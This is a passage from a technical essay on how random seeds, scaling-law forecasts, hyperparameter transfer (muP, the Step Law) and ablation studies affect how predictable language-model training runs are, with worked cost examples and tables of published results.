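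The choice between the lottery and milestone views depends partly on how many skills are near such a threshold at any one time. In Zhao's experiments, results tended to become more consistent as models grew. This suggests a frontier model's established skills don't depend on the seed. Its newest skills might, but nobody has tested this at frontier scale.

### Benchmark scores

Most developers judge a model by benchmarks, which combine many questions and often many skills. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) warns that the random seed can shift accuracy by two to four percentage points when models with 1.3 billion parameters train on 100 billion tokens. So a two-point improvement in a single comparison could easily be luck.

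Averages over several benchmarks vary less between seeds. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens with three seeds. Its average scores on ten benchmarks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Its scores on a separate grammar test differed by 1.6 points. Each score was already an average over six versions of the model saved in the second half of training, so scores from the final version alone would probably have varied more.

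Averages are stable because they combine many skills. Suppose a test covers 100 skills and each model has an independent 50% chance of learning each one. Models would learn 50 skills on average, with a standard deviation of only 5, so their overall scores would be predictable. But nobody could predict whether a given model would learn a particular dangerous or valuable skill.

Yamaguchi's team also tested a brief warm-up on artificial sequences of brackets before ordinary training. It raised the ten-benchmark average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with the three seeds, so the gain was much larger than the noise. On the grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a team with only one seed could have concluded that the warm-up helped or that it hurt, depending on the seed.

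An experiment can therefore detect an improvement only if it is large enough relative to the noise, and longer training can help. A follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), tested "Canon layers", a small addition that lets a model mix information from neighbouring tokens. Noise had largely hidden their benefit in the earlier runs on 100 billion tokens. In runs with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens, Canon layers added 0.8 to 1.5 points to a 13-benchmark average. The worst model with Canon layers outscored the best one without them in all four comparisons. Each comparison used two learning rates rather than several seeds, because a single run with 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000.

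### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train the model further through fine-tuning on examples of good answers or through reinforcement learning. Chance can affect the results of this stage too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they blamed their data and built five more datasets. They spent weeks on this before training one configuration three times with different seeds, which gave scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap between these scores was wider than any effect they had been trying to explain.

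The low score came from one run, which scored 36% on logic questions, against 54% and 56% for the other two, and left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3%. All three models still reasoned in Greek, which was the purpose of the training. The team calculated that it would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm its largest apparent effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points, but it lacked the resources for either.

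Other experiments found less variation, but scores for some individual skills still varied a lot. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model. Most scores had a standard deviation of one to three points across three seeds, but one agent's mathematics score varied by 5.6 points and the other's programming score by 6.9. Three runs give only a very rough estimate, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimated value.

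Harmful effects of training can be similar across seeds. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examined how fine-tuning can make a model stop writing out its reasoning. In one test of an 8-billion-parameter model with two seeds, the share of valid reasoning fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700 in both runs. Across 24 paired-seed comparisons, the final shares differed by at most 6.6 percentage points.

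Reasoning models often face short, difficult mathematics contests, where scores can be especially noisy. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives results for three seeds of a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Training seed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 46.2 | 36.7 | 45.0 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| 1024 | 51.2 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 27.1 | 39.2 |
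| 65536 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 22.5 | 37.1 |
| Largest gap | 5.0 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

Randomness in training may not account for all of these gaps. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each one eight times, choosing its words partly at random. That randomness in word choice alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about three points if the same model were tested repeatedly on the same contest.

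The measured spread between seeds is small for reinforcement learning. *SD-Search* (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters to look up information while reasoning. Across five seeds, the average score had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points after reinforcement learning and 0.7 after fine-tuning. On a test with only 125 questions, it was between 2.2 and 2.8. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to teach models programming, the standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and no more than about 0.5 for models with 32 billion. Reinforcement learning therefore does not obviously depend more on chance than pretraining does. But the repeated runs in each experiment started from the same pretrained model, so they don't capture any variation from pretraining.

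### The largest repeats

The repeated pretraining runs with detailed results are all small. One PolyPythias run at the largest size and one of Allen-Zhu's runs on 100 billion tokens each used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention a larger set from 2024, in which Lovish Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. Each of those runs used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, some 14,000 times less than the $270 million run. No developer appears to have published repeats of a frontier-scale run.

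It is hard to say whether larger runs would be more or less consistent. In Zhao's experiments and in the programming experiment, larger models generally gave steadier results. Large batches should also reduce the noise in each adjustment. But the only outliers in PolyPythias were at the largest size, and frontier training has more stages where something can go wrong.

Evidence is lacking because large training runs are so expensive to repeat. At the chip prices assumed for the $270 million run, each of the 7-billion-parameter models would cost about $20,000 to train, so many laboratories could afford to train ten. But if a $270 million model turns out worse than expected, repeating the run to find out whether the seed was the cause would cost another $270 million. The company would probably rather spend that money on a better training recipe.

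## How well small training runs predict large ones

Changing the random seed barely changes the loss, so a company can hope to predict the result of a large run from small ones. Successful forecasts of this kind are the best evidence for the milestone view. But "predictable" can mean that the loss of a fixed recipe follows a known curve, that researchers can forecast benchmark scores, or that a company can know in advance what useful work a model will do. The tests give strong support to the claim about loss, support the claim about scores for some benchmarks, and give almost no support to the claim about useful work.

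### Making a forecast

Developers start with a ladder, a set of small models of increasing size that share one training recipe. They usually train several models at each compute budget, because the same compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Meta's ladder for its Llama 3 models had 133 runs at ten budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). The developers then fit the curve L = E + A / C^α, where L is loss and C is compute, to the best results and use it to predict the loss at the planned run's compute.

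Suppose the company with $270 million gets a loss of 3.00 at 10^20 FLOP, 2.70 at 10^21 and 2.46 at 10^22. At the chip prices assumed earlier, these three runs cost about $25,000 together. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.24, which is 0.8 times as much. On a curve of this form, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the next four drops are 0.192, 0.154, 0.123 and 0.098. The forecast loss at 10^26 FLOP, slightly less compute than the $270 million run uses, is therefore 1.89. If the drops continued forever, those beyond 10^22 FLOP would add up to 0.96, so the floor E is 2.46 − 0.96 = 1.50. The exponent α is −log₁₀ 0.8, or about 0.097.

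If the true exponent is 0.087, the loss is only 0.018 above the forecast at 10^23 FLOP and 0.038 above it at 10^26. The error is more serious when measured in compute. At 10^23 FLOP, the company has used 1.27 times as much compute as it expected to need for the model it gets. That ratio grows by a factor of 1.27 with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 2.6 at 10^26. At that scale, the company has spent $225 million on a model it expected to cost $87 million.

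Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the general rule that uncertainty about the exponent matters more as the logarithm of the distance grows, and that having to estimate the floor adds further uncertainty. In the example, if the loss at 10^22 had been 2.45 or 2.47 instead of 2.46, the forecast for 10^26 would have been 1.80 or 1.98, and the floor 1.20 or 1.71, so a measurement error of 0.01 changes the forecast by eight or nine times as much. Adding runs to the ladder averages out much of this noise but doesn't help if the formula itself is wrong. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a formula without a floor, fitted to the smaller Pythia models, put the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model 0.50 too low.

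Standard confidence intervals don't cover this risk. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi point out that these intervals assume the formula is correct, and they find them too narrow at compute budgets larger than those of the runs used to fit it.

### Forecasts of loss

The best-known forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate, but it published a graph instead of an error figure and did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

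Marin, which develops language models in the open, ran a test that outsiders can check. It trained 81 small models called Delphi, using up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP each, and fitted a scaling law to the results. It then registered a forecast of the final loss for a 10^23 FLOP run before knowing the result. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The larger model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 630 billion tokens. Training it would cost about $225,000 at the earlier prices.

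Marin also preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a run with the same compute but a different design, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters on each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the model achieved a lower loss, so the forecast was too pessimistic.

Similar curves work on other kinds of data. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data and trained five more models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The worst forecast was off by 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) forecast the loss of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, some trained on data mixtures that the fit had not included. Its average error was 0.15%, and its largest was 0.96%.

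How researchers fit the curve matters a great deal. *Meta Models* (2026) compared methods on the seven Delphi runs that were larger than the 81 in the fit:

| Method | Average error in the loss |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning model that corrects a standard fit | 0.009 |
| Marin's own forecast | 0.018 |
| Standard fit, with separate terms for parameters and tokens | 0.149 |

An error of 0.149 is about as large as the whole gain between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP on the curve Ajroldi's team fitted to its OpenEuroLLM runs. Even the best method's error rose from 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP to 0.032 at 10^23.

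The small models also need careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used a ladder of models starting at 4 million parameters. When the team tried only four hyperparameter settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. A rough one appeared with 64 settings, and an accurate one required 256. The fitted curves then extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude. Further out, separate samples of runs gave very different estimates of the floor, because small models are too far above it to show where it is.

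Much larger errors sometimes count as success. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) used models with 14 and 30 million parameters to forecast the loss of models with up to 600 million, including runs that trained on the same data up to 64 times. The typical error was about 8% of the loss. That may be accurate enough to decide whether more data would help, but in the worked example an 8% error would be larger than the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute.

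A company can also update its forecast during the run. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that researchers can generally estimate the final loss once about a third of the training is done, which for the $270 million run would be after spending about $90 million. These forecasts depend on the recipe continuing to work at the larger size. When Marin reused the recipe of an 8-billion-parameter model for one with 32 billion, most of it carried over, but the loss became unstable after some 70,000 steps and the team had to change the model's design.

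### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers also try to forecast test scores, because customers don't pay for a low loss. They usually use a scaling law to predict the loss, often measured only on the correct answers to the test, and then convert that loss into a score with a second curve, normally S-shaped.

The second step can magnify an error from the first. Suppose the score on some test is

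score = 1 / (1 + e^((L − 1.95) / 0.04))

At the forecast loss of 1.89, the company expects a score of 81%. If the loss comes out 0.038 (2%) higher, as in the example with the wrong exponent, the score is 62%, which is 19 points lower than expected.

The company would also have trouble finding this curve. The largest of its small models has a loss of 2.46 and scores practically zero. Even a run at 10^24 FLOP would score only about 2%. Marin had the same difficulty with Delphi. The probability that the Delphi models assign to correct answers improves steadily, but their benchmark accuracy stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, so Marin fitted its second curve to other developers' models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) objects that a company training beyond the scale of every public model can't do this. Frontier companies have their own earlier models, but those used different recipes and data.

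OpenAI avoided the second step for GPT-4. It forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, directly from compute, using models at least 1,000 times smaller, and registered the forecast before training ended. For each problem it measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power law in compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows an accurate forecast for one group. OpenAI describes the forecasts for four others as almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the sixth group, the easiest problems.

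Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable, because a curve can't be fitted to pass rates too low to measure. But those are the problems on which a new ability would show. Allowing more attempts can help, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends OpenAI's formula to cover multiple attempts and finds that the number of attempts affects how predictable the scores are.

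Such forecasts often fail on benchmarks that were not chosen for their predictability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

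Some of these failures, however, come from how the experiments were set up rather than from the tasks themselves. Scores on the CommonsenseQA test rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a test made up of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better methods may overcome some of these problems. The choice of text for measuring loss can also reverse which of two training datasets looks better, which is more troubling for a company.

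*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, examines what makes a benchmark useful at small scale. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of comparable models, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over the last part of training, both relative to the average score. It reports two tests on 30 benchmarks. The first used models with up to about a billion parameters to forecast the score of a model with 13 billion. The second compared pairs of datasets from a set of 25 training datasets, and checked how often models with 150 million parameters ranked a pair in the same order as models with a billion did.

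They repeated both tests with bits per byte in place of the usual score. Bits per byte measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, whether or not it would have produced that answer.

| Benchmark | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte | Pairs ranked correctly, usual score | Pairs ranked correctly, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 4.3% | 0.4% | 89% | 92% |
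| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 74% | 95% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.6% | 5.9% | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (programming) | 23.6% | 1.0% | 68% | 95% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 7.6% | 27.8% | 60% | 62% |
| Average of all 30 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 77% | 84% |

A developer who used small models' usual GSM8K scores to choose between datasets would have done slightly worse than chance. Differences in signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well small models ranked the datasets, so a developer can tell with fairly little compute which benchmarks to trust. The average score across all the benchmarks is easy to forecast even though some individual scores are not, much as average scores were stable across seeds.

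Using bits per byte usually improves forecasts, though SQuAD is a clear exception. Even with an accurate forecast of bits per byte, the developer still needs the second curve to predict how many problems the model will solve.

Other researchers think the two-step method is at fault. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful information, and trains a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. Apple's *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* doesn't use the loss, and finds that a simple power law relates compute to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. The power law extrapolated better than the two-step method on models with up to 17 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict the failures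 that Lourie, Hu and Cho found elsewhere, because scores are easier to predict on popular benchmarks where small models already score above chance.

### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws came later to reinforcement learning, where the natural measure is the share of tasks that the model gets right. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore used an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

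S = S₀ + (S_max − S₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here S₀ is the starting score, S_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway between the two, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) and continued the run to 100,000. The score followed the forecast closely. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extended the run to 45,000, and the score again matched the forecast closely. From three repeats of a shorter run, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 0.02.

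This is a much easier test than OpenAI's or Marin's. The forecast extended to only two or three times the compute covered by the data, and the data came from the early part of the same run, so the company would have spent a third to a half of the money before it could make the forecast. Curves that are levelling off are also easy to extend. If B is 1 and a run has already made 80% of its total gain, doubling the compute brings it to 89%, so a forecast of no further progress would be off by only nine percentage points.

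The experiments are more useful for choosing between recipes. Some recipes that led early on had lower ceilings. Allowing the model to write longer answers, for example, slowed its progress at first but led to a better final score. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A company that looked only at early scores could pick the wrong recipe, and fitting curves would give it a chance to notice. However, the forecasts held only for recipes that stayed stable, and some became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

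Khatri's team also tested the model mainly on 1,000 problems held back from the collection it trained on. Scores on a separate mathematics contest rose too, but the team did not forecast them in the same way. Companies also report steady gains. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes long "log-linear" improvement from reinforcement learning, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by about the same amount. A straight line of this kind fits the middle of an S-shaped curve almost as well as the curve itself does, so steady gains so far don't show how close the ceiling is.

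### Useful abilities

The benchmarks in these forecasts are mostly short questions with known answers. None of the forecasts concerned whether a model could run a software project or help someone build a weapon. Forecasting a new ability is harder than forecasting a familiar score, because the developer may have no test for it and the small models may show no sign of it. The experiments with hundreds of seeds also showed that two models with nearly the same loss can differ in whether they have a particular skill.

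OpenAI gave an example of a task on which extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do badly. In the task, called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A company may need only the weaker claim that reaching a lower loss for the same money will on average give it a better model, even if it can't say what the model will be able to do. Lourie and Cho's 2026 paper relies on earlier findings that models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they learned from the same data. Points from runs with different amounts of repetition also fell on a single curve in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. If these findings hold, the company could reasonably treat the large run as a safe purchase in this sense.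 The same forecast is much less useful to a regulator who needs to know whether the next model will have a specific dangerous ability.

The proviso about data is a serious limit, because much of the work of improving a recipe is changing the data. When the data changes, loss is no longer a reliable guide, and the developer must go back to comparing benchmark scores.

### Are the published successes typical?

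Developers have more reason to publish a good forecast than a bad one. If only 30% of forecasts come within 1% of the true loss, and developers publish 90% of these but only 10% of the others, then 79% of published forecasts will be within 1%. Researchers can also try several formulas after seeing the result and report the one that worked. The spread from 0.009 to 0.149 in the Delphi comparison shows how much the choice of formula can matter.

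Registering a forecast in advance removes the second problem, and also the first if the developer has announced the test publicly and can't quietly drop it. That makes Marin's forecasts better evidence than a larger number of fits made afterwards. Large collections of old runs also help, because nobody picked the runs for being easy to forecast. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 existing models, according to MIT News. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* took 245 runs from the work behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, fitted those with up to 4 billion parameters, and forecast the loss of nearly all the larger ones with an average error of 1.3%. Selective publication therefore doesn't fully explain the regularity in loss, although it may well explain errors below 1%.

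Companies tend to scale up only proven recipes, which also makes large runs look more predictable. This matters little for the company's decision, since it would apply the same filter. But a run that breaks down may never appear among the forecasts, so their accuracy doesn't show how often recipes stop working at full size.

The public tests are also small. Marin's largest runs used 1/1,200 as much compute as the $270 million run. The GPT-4 forecast is the only one described here for a model at the frontier of its time, and the only account of it comes from OpenAI. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before large runs begin, and hoped this would become common in the field. A public series of such forecasts, including those that turned out wrong, would be much stronger evidence for the milestone view than another good fit.

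## Hyperparameter search and published ablations

The forecasts in the previous section assume that the developer already has a good recipe. To find one, the developer searches for the best hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the batch size, and runs ablations to decide which new ideas to include. Tuning hyperparameters now takes fairly little compute and is fairly predictable. Finding useful new ideas depends more on chance, because most ideas fail in controlled tests and a few changes account for most of the progress that researchers can trace.

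### Why a bad learning rate wastes a run

Suppose a model had only one parameter, w, and its loss were w², so that zero would be the best value. At each step, training moves w against the slope of the loss, which is 2w, and the learning rate η sets how far:

new w = w − η × 2w = (1 − 2η) × w

If η is 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and almost none is left after 100 steps. If η is 0.001, 82% is left after 100 steps. If η is 1.1, each step jumps past zero and lands further away than it started, and after 100 steps the error is about 80 million times its original size.

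Real models fail in the same two ways. When the learning rate is much too high, training diverges, meaning the loss shoots up and the model becomes useless. When it is too low, the model learns slowly and ends up worse than it could have been for the same money. A rate that is too low is harder to notice because the loss still falls smoothly. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined a recipe based on GPT-3 that many researchers had copied for models with about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate let the model reach the same loss in about half the training.

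### What a full search costs

The most thorough way to tune hyperparameters is a grid search, which trains one model for every combination of settings. Eight learning rates and eight batch sizes require 64 runs, and adding a third setting with eight values raises the total to 512.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained a one-billion-parameter model 120 times, each time on 100 billion tokens, varying only the learning rate and batch size. Each run used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $1,350 at the chip prices assumed earlier, or about $160,000 for the whole grid. The same 120-run grid at the scale of the $270 million run would cost $32 billion. As *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out, developers can typically train a frontier model only once at full size.

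The small grid costs only 0.06% as much as the $270 million run, so a company can afford a lot of tuning on small models, as long as the results carry over to the large one.

### Copying settings from a small model

Simply copying a small model's learning rate to a larger model doesn't work. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate for a simple network shifted by about a factor of ten as its width (the number of values each layer passes to the next) grew from 256 to 8,192. When they copied settings from a small translation model to one four times as wide, training diverged.

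A wider layer needs a lower learning rate because each training step changes its values by more. Each value in a layer is a weighted sum of n values from the layer before, where n is the width. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. But a training step moves all the weights in a direction that suits the current input, so the n resulting changes to the sum mostly have the same sign and their total grows in proportion to n. If each change is 0.01, one step changes the sum by about 1 at width 100 and about 100 at width 10,000, so the wider layer needs a learning rate 100 times lower to change by the same amount.

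The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, looks those numbers up instead of summing over n values, so its learning rate should stay the same as the model gets wider. A single learning rate for the whole model therefore won't suit every layer. If it is low enough for the wide layers, the embeddings hardly learn.

Yang's team solved this with the maximal update parametrization, or muP, which scales each part of the model separately. For Adam, a widely used optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into adjustments), the main rules for a model k times as wide are:

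| Part of the model | Learning rate | Variance of the random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by k | Divided by k |
| Output layer | Divided by k | Divided by k² |

With these rules, the best base learning rate for a narrow model is also close to the best for a wide one. The team tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that was 16 times as wide. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model, which then performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison was imperfect because the team had switched to more precise arithmetic after training kept diverging, and its rerun of the original recipe used a different form of attention by mistake.

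It is a little surprising that the best settings for a small model also work for a large one. The two models have to be similar enough to share those settings, yet the small model's loss has to be much worse, or nobody would need the large one. Yang and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for why both should be true at once.

The theory behind muP also covers only width. Yang's team found by experiment that settings usually carry over to deeper models, larger batches and longer training, but they did not expect this of settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Standard weight decay shrinks parameters in proportion to the learning rate, so muP weakens the decay whenever it lowers the learning rate. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), the best learning rate then stops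 carrying over in longer runs, and making the decay independent of the learning rate fixes this. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that muP's transfer works mainly early in training.

Developers have added rules to cover some of these gaps. For longer runs, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* scales the learning rate inversely with the cube root of the training length, so a run eight times as long uses half the learning rate. Some parts of muP may be unnecessary. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) examined all 16 combinations of the differences between muP and the standard setup, and found that scaling the embedding layer's learning rate properly was enough to make the standard setup work about as well as muP.

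### Formulas for the learning rate and batch size

Another approach is to find the best settings for many small models and fit a formula to them, much as a scaling law fits the loss. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models for this purpose and arrived at what they call the Step Law:

best learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

best batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the parameters lowers the best learning rate by 39%. Doubling the data raises it by 24% and raises the best batch size by 49%.

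On the 120-run grid, which the team had kept out of the fit, the Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.094% of the best one found, while four earlier formulas missed it by 0.37% to 0.95%. These small differences are expensive at full size. On the example loss curve from the previous section, a loss 0.95% too high would waste about 37% of the compute in the $270 million run, or about $100 million. An error of 0.094% would waste about $12 million. The Step Law experiments took nearly a million chip-hours, or about $2 million at $2 an hour, so a company could repeat all of them for less than 1% of the cost of its final run.

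The formulas give different learning rates. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted one to their OpenEuroLLM runs and compared it with others. For a model with one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, their formula gives a learning rate of 0.0006, the Step Law gives 0.0016, and an earlier formula by Tomer Porian and colleagues gives 0.0021. For the $270 million run, the three give 0.00005, 0.00006 and 0.00018. The first two results are probably close by coincidence, since the same two formulas differ almost threefold on the smaller model, where both teams had data. Differences in data, model design and batch size may explain part of the variation.

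A formula is more reliable close to the runs it was fitted to. Ajroldi's team tested theirs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit. On average, its predictions were off by 37% for the best learning rate and 22% for the best batch size. These errors are less serious than they sound, because neighbouring learning rates in the team's grid differed by a factor of two, and Li's team found that the loss is nearly flat around the best settings.

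The Step Law's errors can be larger for models whose size is further from those used to fit it. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested it on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, about 30 to 230 times smaller than the smallest model used to fit the law. A formula of the same form still fitted, but the original gave learning rates about four times too high. The small models were trained on simple children's stories with a small vocabulary, so size may not be the only reason for the error. A company that used the Step Law for a trillion-parameter model would be extrapolating in the other direction, to a model a thousand times the size of the largest one used to fit the law.

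A formula for learning rate and batch size can also mislead a company that uses only the learning-rate part. Ajroldi's team found that the best learning rate rose with the amount of data when they tuned it together with the batch size, but fell when they held the batch size fixed. A company whose hardware determines its batch size could therefore adjust the learning rate in the wrong direction.

These problems make tuning imperfect, but its results are still far from random. A developer can check a formula at a series of intermediate sizes before starting the large run, and each check takes little compute.

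### How many ideas work

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) reimplements dozens of published changes to the transformer and tests them in a model with 223 million parameters. Of the 51 variants listed in the results, 15 ended with a lower loss than the baseline, 35 with a higher loss and one with the same loss.

Only eight variants lowered the loss by more than 0.02. Five of them used gated activation functions, in which one part of a layer scales the output of another. The other three added many parameters but used only some of them on each token. The larger gains came from about two ideas, and both have since become common in leading models.

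Some of the variants that failed to lower the loss were meant to save memory or computation instead. The team also gave nearly every variant the same hyperparameters, which may have suited the baseline better. To see how much this mattered, they tried 25 further configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and neither matched the baseline. Faulty code is also unlikely to explain the failures. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the implementations, and all six who replied said they were correct.

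Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks:

| Result with 1.2 billion parameters | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Better, and passes a strict statistical test | 2 |
| Better, but possibly by luck | 4 |
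| No clear difference | 7 |
| Worse | 6 |

The best change added 0.9 percentage points and the worst subtracted 16. The strict test was necessary because, at the usual 5% threshold, testing 19 useless changes would have a 62% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Even the two successes are uncertain, because the test treats the noise as known exactly, although the team estimated it from only three baseline runs.

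The team then tried 12 of the changes in a model with 3 billion parameters. One of the two successes, HybridNorm, diverged with all three seeds at about the same point in training, so the cause was probably the design rather than bad luck. Seven other promising changes all beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking changed, and the best of them at the smaller size came sixth at the larger one. The smaller test was therefore a good guide to whether a change would help, provided training stayed stable, but a poor guide to which would help most. The seven results are not independent, because the team compared them all with a single baseline run.

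Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements among the more than 40 changes in the 2021 study, so roughly one change in ten succeeded in each study. All of these ideas had looked good enough to publish, so a company's untested ideas presumably fail more often.

### Choosing what to measure

Loss is a more sensitive measure than benchmark scores. On the OpenEuroLLM curve, an idea with a compute multiplier of 1.2 would lower a small model's loss by about 0.025, nine times the standard deviation between seeds. A single pair of runs would usually be enough to detect the improvement.

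But loss can poorly predict benchmark performance when a model's design changes. Sigmoid attention, one change that Zhao's team tested, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark scores by 16 points. A company that screened ideas by loss alone might have thought the change nearly harmless.

Allen-Zhu proposes artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links without writing down the steps. Even small models differ clearly on these tasks, so each test takes little compute. The Canon layers discussed earlier, which added only about a point to ordinary models' average benchmark scores, increased the depth of reasoning on such tasks by 200% to 400%. The tasks identified a change that helped, but the size of the gain on them is a poor guide to how much it helps a full model.

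### Rival optimizers with equal tuning

Most developers have long used an optimizer called AdamW. Inventors of other optimizers typically claim that theirs reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning every optimizer with the same care. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change lowered it by that much.

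No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up was about 1.1×, and the resulting models did no better on benchmarks than those trained with AdamW. For the company with the $270 million run, a true 2× speed-up would save $135 million, while 1.1× would save about $25 million. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to 16 of the runs suggests that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

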